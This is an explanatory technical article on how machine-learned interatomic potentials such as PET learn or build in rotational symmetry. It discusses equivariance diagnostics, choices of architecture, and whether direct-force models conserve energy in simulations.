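Shifting the whole structure doesn't change the arrows, and attention doesn't depend on the order of the edges, so these two symmetries are built into PET. It has to learn symmetry under rotation and reflection from rotated and reflected copies of the training structures.

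Domina and colleagues trained PET for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) on a varied collection of molecules and materials. It learned to predict the energy, the force on each atom, and the stress, a symmetric 3 × 3 table that describes how a material pushes back when deformed. The model predicted forces and stress directly, so it had to learn how they rotate. Forces computed as slopes of the energy would rotate correctly whenever the energy is invariant. Direct predictions can speed up simulations, as *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning* (2026) explains, but the resulting forces may not conserve energy.

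### Measure A: the spread after turning back

The first measure, A, applies to outputs. Turn the structure to every orientation, run the model each time, and rotate each output back. An equivariant model gives the same result every time, and A is the standard deviation of the results:

m = average over g of ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx)

A² = average over g of ‖ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx) − m‖²

Suppose a model predicts a force in the plane at four orientations, and rotating the predictions back gives (1.1, 0), (0.9, 0), (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their mean m is (1, 0), and each lies 0.1 from it, so A is 0.1.

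If y is the true force, the average squared error over all orientations splits into two parts:

average squared error = ‖m − y‖² + A²

A model that always predicts twice the true force has A = 0, because all of its error is in the first part. Averaging a model's predictions over all orientations removes the second part and leaves the first.

In practice, Domina and colleagues average over a grid of orientations. The grid gives the exact average if no component of the output varies faster with orientation than a chosen limit. An error like the sin 16θ term in the section on measurement could remain if the grid is too coarse.

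On test structures, the median ratio of A to the model's absolute error was 10 per cent for energy, 31 per cent for forces and 26 per cent for stress. Broken symmetry therefore accounts for little of the total error. If A were 31 per cent of the root-mean-square error over all orientations, removing it would lower that error by only 5 per cent, since √(1 − 0.31²) ≈ 0.95. These ratios are relative to the model's own error, though, and PET models score near 0 on the strict rotation test in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), where potentials with the symmetry built in score near 1.

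A prediction that changes with orientation also tends to be less accurate. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, tested whether broken symmetry causes the largest errors. It used PET to predict infrared and Raman spectra, which show how molecules absorb and scatter light. The worst predictions depended on orientation more than ten times as much as good ones. For one molecule, the similarity between the predicted and reference spectra ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation. Yet averaging over orientations brought that spectrum no closer to the reference, and it clearly helped only one of the poorly predicted molecules. The failures mostly involved chemistry that was rare in the training data, so the lack of similar examples probably caused both the large errors and the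 broken symmetry.

### Measure B: which components a layer contains

Computing A requires the action matrix, which is unknown for a hidden layer. Domina and colleagues therefore use a second measure, B, which gives the share of each irreducible component in the activations.

A flat example shows the idea. Suppose we turn a molecule through an angle θ in the plane, and one activation varies as

t(θ) = 2 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ

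The constant part doesn't change under rotation. The cos θ part goes through one cycle per turn, like a component of an arrow, and the cos 2θ part goes through two. The squares of the three parts average 4, 2 and 2 over the circle, and the cross terms average to zero. The total is 8, so the parts contribute 50, 25 and 25 per cent of it.

We can separate the parts without knowing the formula by averaging 2 cos(kφ) · t(θ − φ) over all angles φ. For k = 1, this gives 2 cos θ, because the other parts average to zero. The factor 2 cos(kφ) is the trace of the action matrix for the part with frequency k, and B uses the corresponding traces for rotations and reflections in three dimensions.

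Each component has an angular order. A component of order 0 is a scalar, a single number that rotation doesn't change. A component of order 1 is a vector, and one of order λ has 2λ + 1 numbers, which vary faster with rotation as λ grows. The stress has six independent numbers, one of order 0 and five of order 2. Each order also has a mirror-odd version, which rotates the same way but changes sign an extra time under reflection. For example, the signed volume a · (b × c) of the box spanned by three vectors is a mirror-odd scalar.

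B tracks each activation separately, so it doesn't need an action matrix for the layer, but for the same reason it can't prove equivariance. For example, a model that predicts the correct force but with x and y swapped has all of its output in the vector component, yet its predictions don't rotate correctly. A detects this error. B also complements the Lie derivative, which can locate the layer that breaks a symmetry, by showing which components that layer contains.

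### Where the components come from

The untrained model's outputs are mostly scalar, with almost nothing that is above order 2 or mirror-odd. Its message-passing layers are also mostly scalar, but they contain substantial higher-order components that are missing from the last features before the readout. The outputs stay mostly scalar for about the first 20 epochs, whatever the target. Then the scalar share of the force output suddenly drops and the vector share becomes dominant, while higher-order and mirror-odd components also jump. At the same moment, the non-scalar part of the energy output falls almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress appears only around epoch 200.

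A alone would give a misleading picture of this process. The equivariance error of the scalar part of the stress starts low and rises during training. The untrained model predicts almost zero stress, which is trivially invariant, so the error can only appear once the model starts to predict larger stresses.

Measuring B layer by layer shows where each component enters:

| Stage | What it combines | What it can add |
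|---|---|---|
| Geometry inputs | Distance and arrow of one edge | Orders 0 and 1 |
| Edge network | One edge at a time | Higher ordinary orders |
| Attention | Several edges of one atom | Mirror-odd components |
| Readout | Weighted sums of features | Nothing new |

Mirror-odd components can appear only after attention, because before it the network processes one arrow at a time, and a single arrow is not enough to produce them. A mirror-odd vector needs at least two arrows, as in the cross product a × b, and a nonzero mirror-odd scalar needs at least three. Two arrows from the same atom lie in a plane, and reflection in that plane leaves both unchanged. A mirror-odd scalar computed from them must therefore stay the same under the reflection, but it must also change sign, so it is zero.

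These components are weak even after attention. At the start of training, the attention scores consist of a large scalar part and a small remainder. Domina and colleagues expand the softmax in powers of that remainder and find that mirror-odd vectors first appear in the second power and mirror-odd scalars in the third. If the remainder is a tenth the size of the scalar part, the first, second and third powers have relative sizes of roughly 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

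The last features before the readout still contain many components that the target doesn't need. The readout can cancel these components by combining features, though it can't create new ones. For example, the difference between 5 + cos θ and 5 − cos θ keeps only the cosine, and their sum keeps only the constant. Training on rotated copies pushes the readout towards weights that cancel the unneeded components.

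PET uses high orders sparingly, except in its edge features. Domina and colleagues think this supports the common practice of limiting equivariant potentials to order 1 or 2. They also think such models might gain from higher orders in some of their message-passing layers.

### Refitting the readout

If the readout acts as a filter, one can try to improve the filter and leave the rest of the network alone. Domina and colleagues freeze everything before the readout and choose new readout weights that minimise

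L = average squared error + γA²

where γ sets the strength of the extra penalty. Because the readout is linear, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. It requires running the network once over the training set, with each structure in a grid of orientations. They call the procedure purification.

The improvement was modest for most targets, but for the scalar part of the stress, the equivariance error fell by half while the prediction error rose by less than 1 per cent.

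The diagnosis explains most of this. The average squared error already contains A², so L equals ‖m − y‖² + (1 + γ)A². Ordinary training on rotated copies is the case γ = 0, so it already penalises broken symmetry, and a readout that has finished training has little left to gain. The model learned the stress late and was still improving on it when training stopped, so the stress readout had more to gain. The diagnosis doesn't explain why the scalar part of the stress benefited most, even though the order-2 part appeared last.

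Purification also can't remove an error unless some weighted sum of the features cancels it. Abbott and colleagues applied it to a model of carbon-13 nuclear magnetic shielding, which chemists use to interpret magnetic resonance spectra, and the equivariance error fell by only 2 to 11 per cent. Giving each irreducible component its own head, so that the features could specialise, reduced the error by 13 to 25 per cent in the two largest models, more than the 7 to 13 per cent variation between training runs. Averaging several independently trained models also reduced the error. It fell as one over the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four models.

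### A mirror-odd target

The mirror-odd components are weak, which suggests that PET should fit a purely mirror-odd target poorly. To test this, Domina and colleagues used 1,000 slightly distorted copies of bromochlorofluoromethane, a molecule of five different atoms that differs from its mirror image. The target is a sum of signed volumes, one for each set of four atoms. Each volume is that of the box spanned by the arrows from one atom to the other three.

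For about 120 epochs, the model's error stayed flat and only ordinary components were active. Then mirror-odd components appeared in the later layers within a short stretch of training, and both the prediction error and the equivariance error began to fall steeply. The edge network's activations never contained mirror-odd components, as follows from the geometric argument. Domina and colleagues compare the delay to grokking, although here the network also failed on its training examples during the delay.

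A product of three weights shows how such a delay can arise. Suppose a model outputs abc, the target is 1, and all three weights start at 0.1. The output is 0.001, and the gradient for a is proportional to bc, which is 0.01. If all three weights double, the output grows eightfold and the gradient fourfold, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. Domina and colleagues give a similar explanation for PET, where the weak components produce weak gradients until they are large enough to amplify themselves.

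They report no repair for this case. One could test whether adding cross products or signed volumes to the inputs removes the delay. The problem may matter less for practical targets than for this artificial one. Magnetic shielding includes a mirror-odd vector, which needs only two arrows, and PET learned it. However, Abbott and colleagues found it only weakly present in the features, and they still list mirror-odd targets as an open challenge.

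### An order-8 target

The other weakness was at high angular order. Domina and colleagues split the electron density around each atom in organic molecules into components up to order 8, and trained PET to predict only the order-8 part.

Standard PET failed completely, with its error staying flat for all 2,000 epochs and its predictions shrinking towards zero. Its equivariance error still fell, because a prediction of zero is perfectly equivariant. Anyone who monitored only A would have thought the model was improving, so Domina and colleagues also tracked the size of the predictions relative to the target.

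They then replaced the geometry inputs with solid harmonics, standard functions of an arrow that each have a definite angular order. The rest of the architecture stayed the same. On a circle, multiplying cosines shows how hard it is to build order 8 from lower orders:

| Highest input order | Factors needed for order 8 | Size of the cos 8θ term in their product | Result for PET |
|---|---|---|---|
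| 1 (standard) | 8 | 1/128 | Not learned |
| 2 | 4 | 1/8 | Not learned |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | Learned |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | Learned |

For example, cos 4θ · cos 4θ = ½ + ½ cos 8θ, so two order-4 factors are enough to produce order 8, while the product of eight cos θ factors has only a small order-8 term. The third column is only an analogy, since PET doesn't simply multiply cosines. It shows why an input order of 4 can be enough for an order-8 target, but it couldn't have predicted that an input order of 2 would fail. In the two successful models, order-8 components were present in the activations before training began.

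This is the most convincing of the interventions, because B had shown a specific shortage, and changing the inputs to supply what was missing let the model learn a target it couldn't learn before. A network with enough capacity to express a function may still fail to learn it if the necessary components are almost absent at the start.

Richer inputs seem to matter mainly when a high order is the only target. When Abbott and colleagues trained PET on targets that include every order from 0 up to a maximum between 4 and 6, richer inputs made little difference. Learning the low orders may build features that the model can combine into higher ones, or orders up to 6 may just be easier than order 8. High orders still caused some trouble. In one test, the smallest model couldn't learn order 6 until each component had its own head. For electron densities, the equivariance error of orders 3 and 4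 remained at least half as large as the rest of the error, even in the largest model.

### Beyond PET

Domina and colleagues also examined PoLAr-MAE, a model that labels points on particle tracks in liquid-argon neutrino detectors. It too learned rotations from augmented data. Rotating the tracks left most of its labels unchanged, but some points changed class, mainly in fine structures that the model already classified unreliably. The transformer layers gradually damped the higher orders, and the final convolutional layers restored some of them. Domina and colleagues therefore suggest purifying those last layers, but they haven't reported a test.

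The diagnosis therefore covers two architectures, while the interventions cover only PET. Other unconstrained potentials, such as Orb and AllScaip, also score near 0 on the strict rotation test, but that test measures only their outputs, not which components their layers contain. Orb would make a good comparison because, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), its inputs already include spherical harmonics, the angular part of solid harmonics. If the shortage of high orders explains PET's failure, Orb should learn the order-8 target when its harmonics reach a high enough order and fail to learn it without those harmonics.

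Changing the activations directly would also help, because B shows that a component is present in a layer but not that later layers use it. For example, one could remove everything above order 2 from the edge features of a trained PET model and measure how much the force predictions get worse. The method also needs more work for some other symmetries. Rotations can be averaged uniformly over all orientations, but the changes between moving frames in special relativity have no upper limit, so no uniform average over them exists. Researchers would have to choose which of these transformations to sample, and the measured shares would depend on that choice.

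## When should a symmetry be built in and when learned?

PET learned rotational symmetry from rotated copies of its training structures, while many competing potentials have it built in. Anyone designing a network for symmetric data faces the same choice. The options differ in what they guarantee, what they require, and whether they work on a network that is already trained.

### Constraining the layers

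Equivariant layers share weights, as in the quarter-turn example. For a list of n numbers, equivariance to every reordering leaves only two free weights, however long the list is:

yᵢ = αxᵢ + β(x₁ + … + xₙ)

Jegelka and Tahmasebi describe this layer as the basis of DeepSets and PointNet.

The constraint can also be too restrictive. If a linear layer maps vectors in the plane to vectors in the plane and commutes with all rotations, it can only rotate and rescale them. Stacking such layers only produces another rotation and rescaling, and applying a ReLU to each coordinate would break the symmetry. Networks for molecules therefore multiply components together. Products of vectors contain new irreducible components, such as the scalar a · b, which make the layers more expressive but more complicated.

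### Averaging and standard poses

Another approach leaves the network alone and averages its outputs. Take the two-element group that either leaves a number x alone or flips its sign. For any function f, the average is

f̄(x) = (f(x) + f(−x)) / 2

The average f̄(x) = (f(x) + f(−x))/2 is exactly even for any f, because replacing x with −x only swaps the two terms. For example, f(x) = x² + 0.3x becomes x². Averaging does not correct errors in the even part of f. For a larger finite group, f̄(x) is the average of f(g⁻¹x) over all group elements g. If the output should transform with the input, f̄(x) averages ρ(g)f(g⁻¹x) instead, where ρ(g) is the action of g on outputs.

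Sign flips matter in practice because some networks take eigenvectors as inputs, and if v is an eigenvector, so is −v. Twenty eigenvectors have about a million combinations of signs. SignNet, one of Jegelka and Tahmasebi's examples, computes φ(v) + φ(−v) for each eigenvector and feeds the results to a second network, so twenty eigenvectors take 40 evaluations of φ.

Frame averaging uses a small set of transformations that depends on the input. For a cloud of points in three dimensions, one can move the centre to the origin and line up the principal axes (the directions of greatest spread) with the coordinate axes. Each axis can point either way, which gives eight versions of the cloud. Averaging any network's output over these versions makes the result exactly invariant to rotations, reflections and shifts.

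Using a single standard pose takes the least computation. Sorting a list, for instance, makes anything computed from it independent of the original order. But a small change in the input can make the standard pose jump. Sorting the pairs (5, 1), (3, 7) and (3, 8) gives (3, 7), (3, 8), (5, 1). If the 3 in (3, 7) becomes 3.01, the first two pairs swap places, and the network's output may jump as well. No sorting rule avoids this, because no continuous standard order exists for two or more points with two or more coordinates. Frames have a similar problem when two principal axes are equally long. This is serious for an interatomic potential, since a jump in the energy leaves the force undefined at that point.

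### Penalties and augmentation

Penalties and data augmentation make a symmetry more likely but don't guarantee it. A penalty can also make a network less sensitive in general. Gruver and colleagues found that image classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and that the gap was larger for images unlike the training data.

| Method | Symmetry | Network runs per prediction | Use on a trained model |
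|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant layers | Exact | 1 | No, needs a new model |
| Group averaging | Exact | One per group element | Yes |
| Frame averaging | Exact, may jump | One per frame element | Yes |
| Standard pose | Exact, may jump | 1 | Yes |
| Penalty | Approximate | 1 | With further training |
| Augmentation | Approximate | 1 | With further training |

Methods that wrap a trained model make it symmetric without making it accurate. If a network was trained only on upright images, averaging its predictions over rotated copies of an input mixes good predictions with bad ones.

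### The price of exactness

Fifty items have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so nobody can average over all of them. Averaging over a random sample works surprisingly well. Jegelka and Tahmasebi present a theorem by Tahmasebi and Weber that bounds the mean squared difference between the sampled and full averages. For a sample of m transformations, and functions of size at most 1, the bound is a constant times

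log|G| / m

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. For 50 items, log|G| is about 148, so roughly 15,000 random orders bring the bound down to 1 per cent, apart from the constant. The bound holds for all such functions at once, so the same sample keeps working while the network trains. In a small experiment with a group of about a million elements, a single draw of 32 was enough.

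Exact symmetry requires averaging over far more transformations than approximate symmetry does. For example, the function x + y + xy averages to zero over the four ways of flipping the signs of x and y. Averaging over only "flip neither" and "flip both" removes x + y but leaves xy, and no weighted average over fewer than all four removes all three terms. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that exact symmetry requires averaging over the whole group, even for polynomials of moderate degree.

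Constraining the weights can take much less computation than averaging. If a layer commutes with two transformations, it also commutes with their product, so the constraint only needs to be imposed on a set of transformations that generates the group. For permutations of 50 items, the 49 swaps of neighbouring items are enough, and every finite group G has a generating set of at most log₂|G| elements. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and others used this to fit exactly invariant functions in time that grows with the cube of log|G|. Their result covers a form of regression with a convex objective, which ordinary neural networks don't have. Still, it shows that exact invariance takes a lot of computation mainly when the model is a black box.

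### The case for building it in

Symmetric functions are easier to learn because there are fewer of them. A function on a circle is a sum of sines and cosines, but if reflection leaves it unchanged, only the cosines remain, so there are half as many coefficients to estimate. Jegelka and Tahmasebi proved a general version for kernel regression on evenly spread data, showing that invariance under a finite group helps as much as multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group. Continuous groups help even more because they lower the dimension of the problem.

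The gains can be large in practice. Jegelka and Tahmasebi cite the equivariant potential NequIP, whose developers reported that it outperformed existing models with up to a thousand times less data. But those models also differed from NequIP in other ways. In theory, the symmetry doesn't have to be built in to get the full statistical gain. In the same kind of regression, augmenting the data with a number of random transformations proportional to log|G| is enough.

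In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison between a standard transformer and the Geometric Algebra Transformer, a similar architecture with symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts built in. The networks predicted the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. Each object was a mesh of triangles, with one token per triangle. Both networks treated the triangles as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid body, so the main difference between them was the geometric symmetry.

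They first varied the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. The test error of both networks fell as a power of the budget, and the equivariant network's error was lower by a similar factor at every budget.

They then fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens. The equivariant network needed less data than the standard one, but augmentation largely closed this gap, given enough passes through the data. For this task, then, saving compute is a stronger reason to build in the symmetry than saving data.

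Even that argument depends on how one measures computation. Brehmer and colleagues estimate the number of operations as a constant times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The constant is 6 for the standard transformer and about 61 for the equivariant one, which reuses each weight more often. With 10¹⁸ operations and 10 billion tokens, the standard network could have 17 million weights and the equivariant one only 1.6 million. This count includes the extra operations in the equivariant layers, but not how efficiently the hardware runs them. The equivariant code used the processors less efficiently, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, so a team that pays for processors by the hour might not see the advantage until the code is faster.

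### The case for learning it

Some prominent models of molecules have moved away from built-in symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues mention AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, and a model by Wang and colleagues that generates three-dimensional molecular shapes. Neither development team found a benefit from equivariant architectures, and both chose ordinary networks with augmentation. These were design decisions within large systems, so they don't isolate the effect of symmetry, but they do show that a leading model can work without built-in symmetry.

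An ordinary transformer also runs on operations that chips and software already handle well, and its designers can change any layer without checking that the symmetry survives. If the remaining symmetry error matters, they can reduce it later by averaging. A large ensemble trained with augmentation, of the kind Gerken and Kessel showed to be equivariant, suits someone who wants an ensemble anyway, for example to estimate uncertainty. For a small group, averaging one network over the group is better because it is exact and needs only one training run.

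### What a score near zero means

In October 2026, *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* compared 64 pretrained potentials on 14 properties that the true energy surface must have. The rotation test takes a cluster of 13 atoms, rotates it in eight random ways, and averages two discrepancies. The first, d_E, is the change in energy, which should be zero. The second, d_F, is the difference between the forces on the rotated cluster and the original forces after rotation. The score is

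exp( −( d_E / 0.001 eV + d_F / 0.001 eV/Å ) )

averaged over clusters of ten different elements. (An electronvolt, eV, is a unit of energy, and eV/Å is the matching unit of force.)

Potentials with rotational symmetry built in, such as MACE, GRACE and NequIP, scored above 0.98, with most scores at 1.000. The PET, Orb and AllScaip models scored 0.000.

The second result looks damning partly because the scale is very strict. A force discrepancy of 0.01 eV/Å gives a score of at most exp(−10), or 0.00005, which rounds to 0.000. For comparison, the study fine-tuned one of the MACE potentials in three ways, and the average force errors on new structures were between 0.055 and 0.151 eV/Å, so a symmetry error less than a fifth of the smallest of these would already round the score to zero. If PET's median ratio of 31 per cent between symmetry error and total force error applied, a total error of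 0.055 eV/Å would mean a symmetry error of 0.017 eV/Å and a score of about 0.00000004. These figures come from different models and structures, so the comparison is only rough. The score also rounds to 0.000 whether the discrepancy is 0.01 or 1 eV/Å, so anyone choosing between unconstrained potentials needs the raw discrepancies.

On the other 13 tests, the gap between the two kinds of model can be small. PET-OAM-XL scored above 0.9 on eight of them, and NequIP-OAM-L on nine.

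The results also show that a model with built-in symmetry can still fail symmetry tests. The two versions of EquiformerV2, whose developers call it an equivariant transformer, scored only 0.05 and 0.02 on rotation. Low-precision arithmetic adds to the discrepancy, and so would any step inside a layer that is only approximately equivariant. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 on rotation but only 0.04 on reflections, which its architecture doesn't enforce. Inverting a crystal through its centre should leave the stress unchanged, so one can correct the reflection error by running the model on both the original and inverted crystals and averaging the two stresses. This is again an average over a two-element group. It makes the symmetry exact without retraining, but doubles the computation.

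Built-in symmetry also survives later training. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a MACE potential on one material, the symmetries stayed exact and the force error was the lowest of the three methods. But exact symmetry doesn't guarantee a reliable potential. When the fine-tuned model was used to simulate a related crystal at 300 kelvin, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and the simulation then broke down. Fine-tuning can weaken a learned symmetry, so it is worth measuring again afterwards.

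### When the true symmetry is only approximate

An exact constraint does harm, given enough data, if the true function breaks the symmetry. Suppose the true function is y = x² + 0.1x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best even function is x², and its mean squared error is 0.01 × ⅓, or about 0.0033, however much data there is. A model that also fits the coefficient of x avoids this error but has to estimate one more number, which adds about 1/n to the error for n examples with noise of variance 1. The constraint therefore helps with fewer than about 300 examples and hurts with more.

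Sometimes a better choice of inputs restores the symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues gave their networks the direction of gravity as an input and rotated it along with the scene, which made the rotational symmetry exact again.

When nobody knows what breaks a symmetry, the data can be used to decide whether to enforce it. Otto and colleagues propose that a model should break a physically reasonable symmetry only if the data provide enough evidence. They arrange the Lie derivatives for all the candidate generators in one matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which the model breaks the symmetry. For example, let f(x, y) = x + y, with shifts along x and y as the candidates. Both shifts change f, but the rank is only 1 because moving along (1, −1) leaves f unchanged. Minimising the rank is hard, so they penalise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to push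 the small ones to zero. The model then breaks a symmetry only where the better fit outweighs the penalty.

One can also test the data for symmetry before choosing an architecture. Jegelka and Tahmasebi show that random transformations are enough to bound the worst violation, without searching the whole group. For a suitable measure of the distance between the original and transformed data, the largest distance is at most twice the average. This is because any transformation g is the product of gh⁻¹ and h. If h is random, so is gh⁻¹, and the distance for g can't exceed the sum of the distances for these two. A small average therefore rules out a large violation anywhere in the group. This tests only whether the inputs are symmetric, so it can't show that a 6 and an upside-down 6 should have different labels.

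Exact equivariance can be a problem even when the underlying laws are symmetric. If a transformation g leaves the input x unchanged, it must also leave the output of an equivariant model f unchanged, since f(x) = f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x). A ball balanced on top of a round hill will roll off in some direction, but an equivariant model given only the hill and the ball must predict no sideways movement. Generative models often have to produce one of several equivalent outputs in this way, so they need a random input or some other means of breaking the symmetry.

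### Which choice the evidence supports

Building in a symmetry makes the most sense when the symmetry is exact, the group is known, and data are scarce or expensive. It is also safer when small violations could accumulate, as in a long simulation, or when other people will fine-tune the model. The benefit persists with large datasets, at least at the scales that Brehmer and colleagues tested, though a slow implementation can remove it.

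Learning is the better choice when the symmetry holds only roughly or the right answer often breaks it. It also makes sense when a fast standard architecture is available and the remaining symmetry error is small enough for the task. Comparing that error with the model's other errors, on data like that used in deployment, helps show whether it is small enough. Benchmarks can be misleading because some datasets store every object in a standard pose, so orientation may carry useful information that an invariant model discards.

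For a model that is already trained, averaging over the group is the natural first step if the group is small. If the group is large, averaging over a random sample of its transformations removes most of the error. Redesigning the network is justified only if the application needs exact symmetry.

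## Does a model of a physical system conserve what the system conserves?

Symmetries and conservation laws are closely linked in physics, and Domina and colleagues cite this link to explain why it seemed natural to build symmetries into models of physical systems. But the link depends on the rules that govern the system's motion, and a trained network's predictions may not follow those rules.

Take two particles on a line whose energy V depends only on their separation, d = x₁ − x₂. The force on each particle is minus the slope of V with respect to its own position:

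F₁ = −V′(d),  F₂ = V′(d)

The two forces cancel, so the total momentum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ stays constant. For a spring with V = ½d² and a separation of 3, the forces are −3 and 3. The symmetry is that shifting both particles by the same amount leaves d, and therefore V, unchanged. If we tie the first particle to a wall with a second spring, shifting the particles changes the energy, and their total momentum is no longer constant.

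### Noether's theorem

Noether's theorem generalises this example to any system governed by an action. For each path that a system could take between a given start and end, subtract the potential energy from the kinetic energy at every moment. Call the difference L, and add it up over time to get the action. On the path that the system really takes, small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to first order. This condition gives an equation of motion for each coordinate xᵢ with velocity vᵢ:

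d/dt (∂L/∂vᵢ) = ∂L/∂xᵢ

Now suppose that a continuous symmetry moves each xᵢ to xᵢ + εKᵢ without changing L. Then

Σ ( ∂L/∂xᵢ · Kᵢ + ∂L/∂vᵢ · dKᵢ/dt ) = 0

Using the equation of motion to replace ∂L/∂xᵢ turns the left side into the time derivative of a single quantity:

d/dt Σ (∂L/∂vᵢ) Kᵢ = 0

The sum is therefore constant. For ordinary particles, ∂L/∂vᵢ is the momentum mᵢvᵢ. A shift moves every particle equally, so K = 1 and the sum is the total momentum. A rotation of the plane has K = (−y, x), so each particle contributes its angular momentum, m(xv_y − yv_x). Shifts in time need a slightly different calculation, which shows that the energy is constant if L doesn't depend explicitly on time.

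| Transformation that leaves the action unchanged | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|
| Shift in space | Momentum |
| Rotation | Angular momentum |
| Shift in time | Energy |

Each symmetry gives only its own conservation law. A ball flying without air resistance keeps its horizontal momentum but not its vertical momentum, because its energy depends on height. Reflections have no generator, so this argument gives no conserved quantity for them.

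### Symmetry without conservation

An image classifier that is invariant to rotation has no conservation law as a result. It maps an image to a label, and nothing in that calculation moves along a path determined by an action. The label stays the same as we rotate the image, but that is just the invariance itself. (The weights do move during training, which is a separate matter.)

A model that predicts forces describes motion, but equivariance still doesn't guarantee that it conserves energy. For example, the force field F(x, y) = (−y, x) points anticlockwise around the origin. Rotating the plane rotates the forces with it, so the field is exactly equivariant to rotations. On the unit circle, the force has size 1 and points along the direction of anticlockwise travel, so on each lap it does work equal to the circumference, 2π, and adds that much energy to the particle. If the force were minus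 the gradient of an energy, the work would be zero, because the particle returns to its starting point, where the energy has a single value.

Conservation of momentum can fail in the same way. Suppose two particles of equal mass attract each other, but the first feels twice the force that the second feels. This rule is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections, yet the forces don't cancel, so the total momentum changes. Noether's theorem doesn't apply because the symmetry is a property of the forces, not of an action that produces them.

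### Forces with and without an energy

If an interatomic potential computes forces as the gradient of a predicted energy, the sum of that energy and the kinetic energy stays constant when the equations of motion are solved exactly, even if the model is inaccurate. Real simulations advance in small time steps, so the total fluctuates slightly, but it doesn't drift far if the simulation is well designed. PET's predicted energy doesn't change when the whole structure shifts, so the forces computed from its gradient also conserve momentum exactly. These forces conserve the angular momentum of an isolated molecule only approximately, because PET's rotational symmetry is only learned.

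Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, estimate that computing forces as a gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as predicting them directly, and that training takes about three times as much. To see how direct prediction affects physical accuracy, they trained both kinds of PET model on liquid water. The average error was 24.8 meV/Å for direct forces and 19.4 meV/Å for gradient forces.

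Average error doesn't show whether forces conserve energy, so they also looked at the Jacobian J, the table of how each force component responds to each atomic coordinate. If the forces come from an energy, J is symmetric, because the order of two derivatives doesn't matter. The measure

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

is 0 for such forces and 1 for a field like (−y, x). PET's direct forces had λ = 0.004. Orb, a general-purpose potential that had not trained on this dataset, had 0.015.

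Even errors this small can build up. Take a particle on a spring, with force (−x, −y), and add a small swirl s(−y, x). For small s, λ is about s. The energy of an anticlockwise orbit then grows by a factor of about e^(2πs) per lap, and the energy of a clockwise orbit shrinks by the same factor. Most motions mix the two, so the growing part eventually dominates. With s = 0.004, its energy grows by about 2.5 per cent per lap.

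Bigi and colleagues saw runaway heating in simulations of isolated water at about 300 kelvin. The temperature rose by about 7 kelvin per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with direct PET forces, and about ten times faster with Orb. With gradient forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value.

Simulations often include a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. A thermostat acting strongly on each atom kept the direct PET model within 0.1 kelvin of the target, but the molecules diffused about five times more slowly, which cancelled the gain in computing speed. A thermostat acting only on the total kinetic energy disturbed the motion less. It held the average temperature within 0.3 kelvin of the target, but the oxygen atoms were 9.9 kelvin too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4.4 kelvin too cold. These errors nearly cancelled in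 the average because water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom.

Rotating the training data doesn't help with this problem, because energy conservation constrains how forces at neighbouring arrangements of atoms relate, and no transformation of a single training example expresses that constraint. In principle λ could serve as a training penalty, but computing the full Jacobian takes up to 3N evaluations for N atoms.

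### Using both kinds of force

Some side effects of direct forces are easy to remove. Subtracting the net force and net torque from each prediction restores conservation of momentum and angular momentum. The lack of energy conservation is harder to correct. When Bigi and colleagues rescaled the velocities to keep the total energy constant, large errors in the motion remained.

Their preferred solution is a model that predicts both kinds of force. The simulation runs on direct forces and uses gradient forces to apply a correction every eighth step. If gradient forces take twice as long to compute, the average step should in theory take 1 + 1/8 times as long as with direct forces alone. In practice the simulation was about 20 per cent slower than with direct forces, and its results were almost indistinguishable from those with gradient forces throughout. Training can also be made faster by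 first training a network to predict direct forces and then fine-tuning its energy output so that the gradient gives accurate forces. This reached the accuracy of ordinary gradient training in much less time.

Checking a finished model also takes less computation now. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* tests whether the Jacobian is symmetric using two random directions, u and v, in the space of all atomic coordinates, without computing the whole matrix. If the Jacobian J is symmetric, uᵀJv equals vᵀJu, so a small step along v must change the force along u as much as an equal step along u changes the force along v. The number of force evaluations needed doesn't grow with the number of atoms.

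### Hamiltonian neural networks

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski applied the same idea to general mechanical systems in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019). Their network outputs one number H for each position q and momentum p, and the motion follows from its derivatives:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Along this motion, H changes at the rate

∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q = 0

so H is constant for every setting of the weights. The learned H need not be the true energy, however. Suppose the true energy is ½(p² + q²), but the network has learned ½(p² + 1.1q²). Starting from q = 1 and p = 0, the predicted motion keeps the learned H at 0.55, while the true energy varies between 0.50 and 0.55. The prediction is slightly wrong, but its energy error stays bounded.

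Hamiltonian networks predict many systems better than ordinary networks do. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues concluded that this advantage comes mainly from predicting acceleration directly and avoiding needlessly complicated coordinates, rather than from energy conservation, which had usually been given the credit. They relaxed the networks' built-in assumptions and found that models without the Hamiltonian constraint matched or beat Hamiltonian networks on systems that conserve energy, and did much better on systems that don't.

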